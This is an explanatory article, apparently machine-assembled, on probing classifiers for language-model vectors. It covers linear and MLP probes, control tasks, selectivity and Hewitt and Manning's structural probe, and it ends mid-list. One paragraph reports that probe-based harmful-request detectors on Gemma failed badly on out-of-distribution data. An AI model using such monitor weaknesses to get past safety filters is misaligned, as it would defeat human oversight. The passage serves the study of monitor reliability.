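# Should diagnostic probes be designed differently from task models?

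## What is a probe, and how does it differ from a tagger or a parser?

A probe is a supervised model that researchers train on another model's internal vectors to find out what those vectors encode. Much of this work concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words from the words around them. Such a network turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nobody labels what the numbers mean or teaches the network grammar. If a probe can still identify nouns from their vectors, it seems fair to conclude that the vectors encode something about nouns.

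Engineers have long built classifiers that pick out nouns, called part-of-speech taggers, and a probe can have exactly the same equations as one of these. Probes for sentence structure can be just as similar to parsers, the programs that work out the grammar of a whole sentence. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a probe should be designed differently from a task model, a model built to do a job such as tagging or parsing well.

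### A linear probe on one sentence

A part-of-speech tag labels a word's grammatical category. The Penn Treebank, a body of English text that linguists annotated by hand, has 45 of these tags. Under its scheme, the six words of "The old dog chased a duck" are tagged determiner, adjective, singular noun, past-tense verb, determiner, and singular noun. A dictionary alone can't determine a word's tag, because "duck" is a noun in this sentence but a verb in "You should duck".

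The sentence next goes through the examined model, the one whose vectors are being studied. In this example, that model is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its standard version has 12 layers, and each layer computes 768 numbers for each word. That list of numbers, written *h*, is the word's representation at that layer. Because the layers mix in information from neighbouring words, "duck" has a different *h* in this sentence than in the other one.

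Freezing the examined model means keeping its weights fixed while the probe trains. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe may have trainable parameters of its own, provided that it does not change the network it measures. To ensure this, they block the training signal from passing from the probe into the network. Otherwise, training would also change the network to fit the tags, and the score would describe the changed network instead of the original.

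The simplest probe is a linear classifier:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

*W* is a table of 45 by 768 weights and *b* is a list of 45 offsets, which makes 34,605 numbers to learn. Multiplying *h* by *W* and adding *b* gives one score per tag, which is a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus an offset. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all 45 exponentiated scores, so *p* holds 45 probabilities that add up to one.

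Training needs a loss function, a formula that turns a prediction and the right answer into a penalty. The usual choice here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct tag. If the probe assigns "singular noun" a probability of 0.9 for "duck", the penalty is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is about 2.3. An optimiser adjusts *W* and *b* in small steps to lower the average penalty over many sentences. As Alain and Bengio point out, a linear probe has no local minima for the optimiser to get stuck in.

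The researcher then counts correct tags on sentences that played no part in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with the first layer of ELMo, another language model of 2018. They trained on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank, and their linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the held-out tags right. They also tried a multilayer perceptron, which puts one or more layers of intermediate units between *h* and the scores. With one such layer the formula becomes

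$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where *g* replaces negative numbers by zero. That small kink lets the classifier express combinations that no weighted sum can, such as "one feature or the other but not both". It scored 97.3.

### Trees and parsers

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In the example, "The" and "old" depend on "dog", "a" depends on "duck", and "dog" and "duck" depend on the verb "chased", which is the root. The tree therefore has five links, or edges, for the six words.

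A parser takes a sentence and returns such a tree. One common design scores every pair of words and searches for the tree with the best total score, so the choice for one word constrains the choices for the others. The loss function can also compare whole trees, penalising the parser when its best-scoring tree differs from the one the linguists drew.

The undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, is the share of the true tree's edges that the predicted tree contains, ignoring each edge's direction and grammatical relation. Suppose a parser links "The" to "old" instead of to "dog" and gets everything else right. It has recovered four of the five edges, so its UUAS is 80 per cent. The score would be the same if the parser also made "chased" depend on "dog", although "dog" actually depends on "chased".

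### How the technique got its names

Researchers trained probes before they called them that. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, regardless of context) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. They wanted a finer-grained evaluation than testing whether the vectors improved an application.

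Alain and Bengio introduced their "probes" a year later for image recognition. They fitted linear classifiers at successive points in the image network ResNet-50 to predict the same object categories the network had learned to predict. The error fell at almost every step deeper into the network, from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 near the output.

The term "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They had trained networks to solve spelled-out sums with brackets and wanted to know which method the networks used. After "five minus, open bracket, two minus three", a network that solves the inner brackets first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. They trained a classifier for each hypothesis to predict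 the sequence of intermediate values from the network's states. The classifiers predicted the running totals far better, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.52. They chose a linear model because it should "merely read out" what the states contain and leave complex computation to the network.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) popularized the phrase "probing task" in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, which presents ten such tasks for vectors that represent whole sentences. One task is to predict the tense of the main verb, and another is to predict the depth of the parse tree. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, counted four names then in use for the technique, including "auxiliary task" and "decoding".

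Several of these names reflect a view about design. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (2019), Chrupała and Alishahi argue that diagnostic models must be simple and interpretable because their purpose is to help people understand a complicated model.

### The same classifier in two jobs

Suppose an engineer needs part-of-speech tags for a search engine. She runs BERT over her documents, leaves it frozen because retraining it would cost too much, and fits softmax(*Wh* + *b*) to the Penn Treebank, where *h* is BERT's vector for a word. A linguist wants to know whether BERT distinguishes nouns from verbs, and he fits the same equation to the same vectors with the same loss. If both start from the same random initialization, they end up with the same weights.

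The engineer and the linguist then use the result differently. The engineer takes her 97 per cent as a fact about her tagger, and if she wants a higher score she can add layers, retrain BERT or add a dictionary. The linguist would like to take it as a fact about BERT, and any of those changes would make that harder. He is more likely to compare one layer with another, or BERT with an untrained copy. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi et al., 2023) describes probes and other supervised models as mathematically equivalent but with different goals.

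A distinction based on goals is imprecise, and people have looked for a firmer one. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared a probe with a parser of equal size. They found little agreement in the literature about how to distinguish probes from parsers, and settled on researcher intent as the main difference. Intent describes the engineer and the linguist well enough, but it can't divide classifiers into two groups, because the same classifier can serve both purposes.

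*False Sense of Security* (2025) examines classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors and flag harmful requests. On Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, a classifier whose harmful training examples all came from one dataset, BeaverTailsEval, scored 99.6 on data of the kind it had trained on but 29.5 on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. That drop is a defect for anyone using the classifier as a filter, but a research result for anyone asking whether Gemma's vectors encode harmfulness, because it suggests that the classifier had learned surface patterns.

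Frozen input doesn't cleanly separate probes from task models either. Belinkov describes task models that learn directly from text, with no restriction to frozen vectors, and whose scores serve as a ceiling for the probe's. But the engineer's tagger uses frozen vectors too, and ELMo was designed largely to supply ready-made vectors to other people's task models. Belinkov also mentions a probe that does more than read frozen vectors, since it learns which of the examined model's own weights to switch off.

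How much of the sentence a classifier sees does not seem to distinguish a probe from a tagger or a parser. Hewitt and Liang note that researchers usually restrict a probe to one word's vector, or a pair, to keep it from doing too much, but an engineer's tagger also takes one vector at a time. Hewitt and Liang's probe for dependency edges takes the whole sentence. For each word, it scores all the words as possible heads and applies the softmax across them. It computes each score from one pair of vectors, as many parsers do. Hewitt and Liang identify two ways this differs from parsing proper: nothing forces the chosen edges to form a tree, and the evaluation leaves out the root. Both differences concern the output, and a researcher could remove them and still be probing.

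Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, observe that conventional classifiers generally have many more parameters than probes. This is surely right as a tendency, but size is a poor criterion for telling the two apart, because some probes are large. Conneau and colleagues wanted tasks for which they could build large training sets, of 100,000 sentences each, so that they could train "parameter-rich multi-layer classifiers" in case the vectors encoded a property non-linearly. A perceptron with 1,000 hidden units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, would need about 813,000 weights on BERT's vectors, more than twenty times as many as the engineer's linear tagger. Even a linear probe can be large. Some early layers of Inception v3, an image network, produce a few million numbers per picture, and Alain and Bengio found that a single linear probe there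 could take up several gigabytes, more than the entire network.

The last possible difference, that a tagger aims for the best possible score and a probe doesn't, fails to separate the two either. Nobody publishes a probe to break the tagging record, but the optimiser minimises the same loss in both cases. Zhu and colleagues list ways in which probing is special, yet grant that probes also maximise performance. In their own experiments, they search over learning rates and batch sizes and keep the version with the highest validation accuracy, as any tagger's builder would. Builders of taggers, meanwhile, often give up accuracy for speed.

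### What the disputed claim could mean

Hall Maudslay and colleagues summarize the common view that probes "should not 'dig' for information, they should just expose what is already present". Few people would object to this statement, partly because it can mean at least three things.

The claim that probes should be designed differently from task models can mean that a probe should have little capacity of its own, so that its accuracy reflects what the vectors encode rather than what the probe has learned to compute. Hall Maudslay and colleagues accept a version of this. They think probes should be more constrained in complexity than task models, but see no reason for any other difference in design.

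It can also be a demand about the training objective. Two probes can have the same learnable weights and differ only in their loss function. One loss might penalise every error in the estimated distance between two words in the tree, while another, taken from parsing, penalises the probe only when the resulting tree is wrong. Measured by parameter count, the parsing loss adds no complexity, but that won't satisfy someone who hopes to see trees emerge from a probe that wasn't trained to produce them.

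Most of the difficulty is in defining "present". If a set of vectors preserves every word of "The old dog chased a duck" in order, a good enough parser could compute the dependency tree from them. In that sense the tree is present in the vectors, but it is also present in the printed sentence. More generally, Hewitt and Liang point out that when a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of the image file as raw code. The code contains just as much information, but a person who meets a lion needs the picture. So "present" has to mean something like "easy to extract", and Belinkov complains that researchers have used words such as quality, readability and usability for this without defining them.

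A recent attempt at a definition comes from Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They call a feature linearly represented at a given layer if some *W* and *b* satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the condition is that a linear probe's average loss ℓ in predicting the feature *y*, over a stated distribution of inputs 𝒟, stays below a stated tolerance ε. Whether it holds depends on the model, the layer, the data and exactly how the question is posed. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nanda and others of a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move,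 accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The results with the black and white labels alone would have suggested that the network represented the board only roughly.

Some researchers want "present" to also mean that the examined model uses the information to produce its output. Lee and colleagues treat that as a separate claim, and a probe of any design is unsuited to testing it. Testing it requires altering the vector and checking whether the output changes to match.

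## Why have researchers kept probes simple?

Most of the case for simple probes comes from a worry about powerful ones. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose the examined model never gives two different sentences the same representation. The representation then determines the sentence, so whatever a program could work out from the sentence, it could in principle work out from the representation.
2. A parser can work out the grammar of a sentence from its words alone.
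3. A probe from a flexible enough probe family, with enough labelled sentences to train on, could therefore learn to recover the grammar from the representation. It would be doing a parser's job on a scrambled copy of the text.
4. This probe would score well whether or not the examined model had learned any grammar, so its score is no evidence that the model had.

These steps explain Hewitt and Liang's point about representations that lose no information. Many researchers assumed that real models do lose some, because several components of a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and most later language models) can map different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and include GPT-2 and Llama, almost surely lose no information.

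Their proof takes two different prompts, *s* and *s′*, and treats the squared distance between the resulting vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Here *r* is the vector at the last position of the prompt. Because the model consists of smooth operations, *d* is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where *d* is zero. The researchers compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two that were identical. They also reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from the vectors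 of GPT-2 Small.

The theorem doesn't cover ELMo or BERT, but for decoder-only models it proves the first step of the argument, which was previously an assumption. It also weakens the case for a common precaution, restricting a probe to one word's vector. This does little to limit the information the probe receives if that vector determines all the text the model has processed so far.

The third step is less secure. To rebuild a prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues ran candidate words through the examined model and looked for a matching vector, which no ordinary probe can do. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the reconstruction has a single correct answer, which is hard to compute efficiently. A "flexible enough" probe with "enough data" could need far more than a perceptron and 40,000 sentences. The lossless argument shows that a good score could come from the probe,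 but not how much of a particular score does.

### Linear probes and the last layer

Alain and Bengio had a different reason for preferring linear probes. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so it can't add information about the input. For a label *y* and the representations *h* at two successive layers,

$$I(y; h_{k+1}) \le I(y; h_k)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, with no limit on computation. By this measure no layer of an image network improves on the raw pixels. But their linear probes on ResNet-50 did better the deeper they went. Alain and Bengio concluded that networks are in the business of making information computationally useful, which mutual information doesn't measure.

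Researchers use linear probes on classification networks because the last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier. The training loss therefore pushes the layers before it to represent the categories in a way that a weighted sum can tell apart. A linear probe on one of those layers measures how separable the categories have become by that point.

This reasoning fits image classifiers better than linguistic probing. Alain and Bengio probed for the same categories the network had learned to predict. A language model also ends in a linear step, but that step scores candidates for the next word, and the model need not represent the current word's part of speech linearly. Lee and colleagues point out that theoretical results on linear structure in language models cover only the final layer. They also cite studies in which linear probes for sentiment did best in the middle layers and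 worse in later ones.

### Control tasks

Accuracy is hard to interpret even with a linear probe. Alain and Bengio placed linear probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8 to 2 per cent on its random features. Researchers therefore often compare a trained model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks check the probe instead.

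A control task keeps the sentences and their vectors but replaces the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. "Duck" might be labeled a determiner both in "The old dog chased a duck", where it is a noun, and in "You should duck", where it is a verb.

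These labels have nothing to do with grammar, meaning or context. To predict them in a new sentence, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and output the label that the word had in training. If the word never appeared in training, the probe can only guess. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

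Each word type has one fixed random label, so a probe that memorises these labels in training can also use them on new sentences. If every occurrence of a word had its own random label, a large probe could memorise the training labels but could not predict new ones, and every probe would score at chance on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

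On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The perceptron with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the perceptron's small lead on real tags may come from its greater expressivity. The perceptron could have scored highly on the real tags through memorisation, though its low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

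They ran the same comparison for dependency edges, where the probe picks the word that a given word depends on. Since sentences vary in length, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The counterpart of a linear probe here is a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a table of weights.

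Each cell below gives accuracy on the linguistic task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity. A few of the published selectivities are a tenth off the difference between the two accuracies because of rounding.

| Probe | Default settings | Dropout of 0.4 | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
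| Tags, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

With default settings, the perceptron with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on real grammar. The bilinear probe was more selective, but its selectivity of 6.6 was much lower than the linear probe's 26.0 on tags. Hewitt and Liang overstate the contrast in their discussion, where they give the bilinear probe's selectivity without regularisation as 16.7, which is its score with dropout.

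### Restraining a probe

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways to reduce a probe's complexity. They lowered the rank of the weight matrices in linear and bilinear probes, which forces the vector through a small number of intermediate values, and they narrowed the hidden layers of perceptrons. They also cut the training set to 4,000 or 400 sentences, penalised large weights (weight decay), stopped training early, and used dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step.

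Dropout was the most popular of these methods among people who built probes, but it didn't reliably make the perceptrons more selective. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of both tagging perceptrons and barely changed that of the edge perceptrons. It did help the simpler probes, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 of the version Hewitt and Liang picked for its selectivity.

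Very narrow hidden layers worked much better for tagging. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer perceptron still tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were far larger than the task required. Smaller training sets also made tagging probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. On dependency edges they reduced accuracy too much, and weight decay was the better choice.

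A probe's parameter count is evidently a poor measure of how much it can memorise. Even the 10-unit perceptron memorised more than the linear probe at its default settings, scoring 80.6 on the control against 71.2, although it has fewer parameters. On vectors the size of BERT's, a 10-unit tagging perceptron has about 8,200 parameters, less than a quarter of the linear probe's 34,605.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten perceptrons with default settings. The perceptrons were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the treebank tags "rental" as an adjective. They were worse at singular proper nouns. For example, they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, while the treebank tags it as singular because it is part of a name. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the perceptron detected one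 sign that the word was a name and another that it was plural, and combined the two itself. If they are right, the category "plural proper noun" came from the probe, and a researcher would be mistaken to read it as a fact about ELMo.

### Which layer of ELMo is better?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

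The reversal comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy dropped from 71.2 on the first layer to 65.2 on the second. The first layer is closer to the raw word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. The first layer's small lead in part-of-speech accuracy may reflect this clue rather than a better encoding of grammar.

The one-layer perceptron tagged 97.1 per cent of words correctly from an untrained network on top of ELMo's raw word vectors, and 97.0 per cent from ELMo's trained second layer. These accuracies give no sign that training added anything about parts of speech to that layer. Selectivity, however, was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer must rely on properties that emerged in training.

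The inference is plausible but indirect, because a control task shows how easily a probe can recognise and memorise words from a given layer, not what the tagging probe used. The reversal is also not quite as general as the paper claims, since the bilinear edge probe was slightly more selective on the first layer, with selectivity of 6.7 against 6.2.

### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can score low because the information is missing or because it is present in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. Conneau and colleagues allowed multi-layer probes for this reason.

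Researchers have since found nonlinear representations in neural networks. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that encodes a word's position in concentric layers, language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others that place numbers on a spiral when they add. No straight line can separate points on an inner ring from points on an outer one, so a linear probe given only the two dimensions containing the rings would fail. A circle is less of a problem, because a straight line can separate any single day from the other six, so a linear classifier could name the day. It could not separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the other three days, even though that grouping follows directly from knowing the day.

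Training does not rule out such arrangements in the middle of a network. Alain and Bengio say that linear separability in intermediate layers is only a by-product of the pressure on the last layer. Later layers can apply non-linear steps to a middle layer's output, so the examined model can use information that a linear probe misses.

Hewitt and Liang's edge results are some evidence that this happens with syntax. At default settings, the two-layer perceptron beat the bilinear probe by 4.9 points, and they concluded that a bilinear function can't extract everything ELMo encodes about trees. They allow that a researcher might then choose a perceptron and tune it for selectivity. The evidence is not very strong, because only the two-layer perceptron was still ahead after tuning, by 1.8 points, and it also did better on the control task. Later syntactic probes have tested non-linear maps more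 directly.

A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that if probes fail on decoder-only models, "it is not because the information is missing". A weak probe's failure therefore doesn't tell us what the vectors contain, and a powerful probe's success is unimpressive for the same reason. Researchers can still use a linear probe to learn how accessible a property is, provided they choose the right labels, as they did with "mine" and "yours" on the Othello network.

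Two 2020 proposals dropped the fixed limit on probe complexity. One treats probing as estimating mutual information, so the best probe is the strongest one available. The other counts the probe's complexity as part of a description length.

### The argument in recent work

Researchers still give the 2019 argument when choosing probes for current models. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of psycholinguistic features in language models, uses linear probes to find out what is directly accessible in the vectors. Its main measure is selectivity, because a linear probe may exploit unrelated properties of words.

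In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), Yang, Jian and colleagues gave language models a written description of someone turning left and right in a room. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99 per cent accuracy in most layers, but were much less accurate about which way the person ended up facing. Yang and colleagues justify using linear probes by arguing that a stronger probe might solve the task on its own. That could happen here because the final orientation is the sum of the turns, which a strong enough probe could add up if the vectors held them individually.

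Yang and colleagues also checked their results with perceptrons in preliminary runs. Accuracy went up, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had trained on images as well as text, still beat LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy still rose through layer 20 and then declined. These results support the comparisons between models and between layers. They give weaker support to the claim that these models encode orientation poorly, because the perceptrons read orientation better, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much better.

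*Refit the Probe* (2026) publishes scores for both kinds of probe. It studies networks trained on formal problems such as parity, which means tracking whether a count is odd or even, and repeats one of its linear analyses with a one-hidden-layer perceptron. At the second layer of one transformer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the perceptron scored 0.969. On a second group of models, trained with a different kind of supervision, the perceptron generally scored lower than the linear probe, in one case 0.525 against 0.560. Because the extra capacity recovered nothing more from that group, the researchers could rule out the linear design as the cause of the difference they had found between the two groups.

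*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports the largest recent test of Hewitt and Liang's measure, covering 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in up to six languages. The probes predicted a word's inflection (past tense or plural, for example) and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. Each word form had a random control label, as in the 2019 experiments. Li and Subramani compared linear probes with perceptrons of 64 hidden units.

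For inflection, linear probes scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer in English, and selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 across models and languages. Lexeme probes scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, but their selectivity stayed close to zero. Li and Subramani attribute the high lexeme accuracy mostly to surface correlations. The low selectivity could also come from the task. Knowing that a word is "walked" is usually enough to know that its lexeme is "walk", so the lexeme task is close to a lookup from word form to label, just like the control. Selectivity would then be near zero even if the vectors encoded word identity perfectly. Selectivity works best for properties that a probe can predict without recognising the individual word.

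On average, the linear probes in this study were more selective than the perceptrons for both properties. For lexemes, the perceptrons were slightly more accurate at most depths but less selective at every depth. Li and Subramani read this as a sign that some of the perceptrons' extra accuracy came from memorisation. The tagging results on ELMo had shown the same thing six years earlier.

Other researchers use the word "selectivity" differently. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained perceptrons to tell yes-or-no questions from questions with words such as "who" and "when". Their control shuffles the labels among whole sentences, and they divide the difference in accuracy by the control accuracy. In English, the best probe reached 97.3 per cent accuracy and a selectivity of 0.95, which puts the control at about 50 per cent,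 or chance. *Refit the Probe* shuffles whole sequences of labels, and its control probes also score at the baseline. A probe can't learn anything from shuffled labels that carries over to new sentences, so controls like these confirm that the real score is above chance, but they can't show whether a probe succeeds by recognising familiar words.

A better adaptation is to build the control around a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching will succeed, where patching means inserting a vector from a model's step-by-step working into another run of the model. Vectors from early in the working succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which leaves position as the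 only useful clue. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat that control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

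## What does the structural probe test, and how was it designed?

Researchers can make a probe's score informative by limiting what the probe can compute, or by building it around a specific guess about how the examined model stores information. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) guessed that the distances between ELMo's or BERT's word vectors roughly match the distances between the same words in the sentence's dependency tree, at least after a suitable linear map. Their structural probe learns that map.

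### Distance in a tree

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The old dog chased a duck", "dog" is one edge from "chased" and two from "duck". "The" is three edges from "duck", because the path runs through "dog" and "chased".

Distance in the tree often differs from distance in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article that accompanied the paper, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four edges away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one edge away. Hewitt and Manning also thought that tree distance could explain how language models make verbs agree with their subjects when other nouns come between the two. The subject is closer to the verb in the tree than any of those nouns.

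The distances between all pairs of words determine the undirected tree, because connecting every pair at distance one reproduces it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the order of the distances, from the nearest pair to the farthest, is enough to recover the tree.

### One linear map for every sentence

A word's vector encodes much more than syntax, so there is no reason to expect distances between raw vectors to match the tree. The probe therefore multiplies the vectors by a matrix *B* before measuring:

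$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by *B*, squares each entry of the result and adds up the squares. The probe learns only *B*, and the same *B* has to work for every pair of words in every sentence. *B* can still be large. BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, has vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a square *B* has 1,048,576 weights, about thirty times as many as the linear part-of-speech tagger on standard BERT.

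Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this worked better in practice, but they left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Ordinary straight-line distances can't reproduce most trees, as the word "dog" in the example shows. It has three neighbours, "The", "old" and "chased", and any two of these are two edges apart. If "The" and "old" are each one unit from "dog" and two units from each other, they must lie on opposite sides of it. "Chased" would then have to lie opposite both, which is impossible.

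Squared distances avoid the problem. Coenen and colleagues make every edge a step of length one, perpendicular to all the other edges. By Pythagoras' theorem, a path of *m* such steps spans a squared distance of *m*. For the example sentence, this gives:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| duck | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| old | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
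| a | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |

"The" and "duck" differ by one in three of the five coordinates, so their squared distance is three, which equals their distance in the tree. The same construction fits any tree of *n* words exactly into *n* − 1 dimensions.

### The loss

Hewitt and Manning train *B* on sentences that linguists have already parsed, by minimising

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\Big|$$

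Here ℓ numbers the sentences, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, and *d<sub>T</sub>* is the true distance in the tree. The inner sum adds up the absolute errors over all pairs of words. Suppose the probe predicts 2.4 for "The" and "duck" instead of the true distance of 3. The error of 0.6 enters the sum twice, once for each order of the two words, and contributes about 0.03 after division by 36, the square of the sentence length. Without that division, long sentences would dominate training, since a sentence of 40 words has 1,600 ordered pairs.

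A 40-word sentence has 780 unordered pairs of words, and only 39 of them are edges of the tree. Most terms in the loss are therefore for pairs with no direct grammatical link.

### Recovering a tree, and two ways to score it

After training, the researcher can turn the predicted distances for a new sentence into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the words without forming a loop and has the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the usual way to find it, Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest edge that connects a new word to the tree. Training the structural probe does not involve this search.

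Hewitt and Manning score the resulting tree by UUAS. They also introduced distance Spearman (DSpr), which scores the predicted distances directly instead of the tree. For each word, they rank the other words by true distance and again by predicted distance, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders match. They average the correlations over all sentences of the same length, then average the results for lengths 5 to 50.

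Suppose the probe predicts these distances from "The" in the example sentence:

| | old | dog | chased | a | duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Predicted distance | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The main mistake in this row is placing "old" slightly nearer to "The" than "dog" is, and the row's correlation is 0.82. If all the other distances are right, the minimum spanning tree joins "The" to "old" instead of "dog", and UUAS is 80 per cent. UUAS depends only on which edges are in the tree, while DSpr also rises when "duck" and "a" are correctly placed far from "The".

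### A second probe for depth

The distance probe can't show which of two linked words is the head and which is the dependent, as *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) notes. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. The deeper word on any edge is the dependent. In the example, "chased" has depth 0, "dog" and "duck" have depth 1, and the other three words have depth 2.

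The depth probe has its own matrix *B* and predicts a word's depth as the squared length of the word's transformed vector, ‖*Bh*‖². Its loss is the sum of the words' absolute errors divided by the sentence length. Hewitt and Manning report how often the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root, and the rank correlation between true and predicted depths.

### ELMo, BERT and four baselines

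The experiment used the Penn Treebank, with its trees converted to the Stanford Dependencies scheme. Hewitt and Manning trained separate probes on each layer of ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so they averaged the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word.

They wanted baselines that contain features useful to a parser but can't parse by themselves, and chose four:

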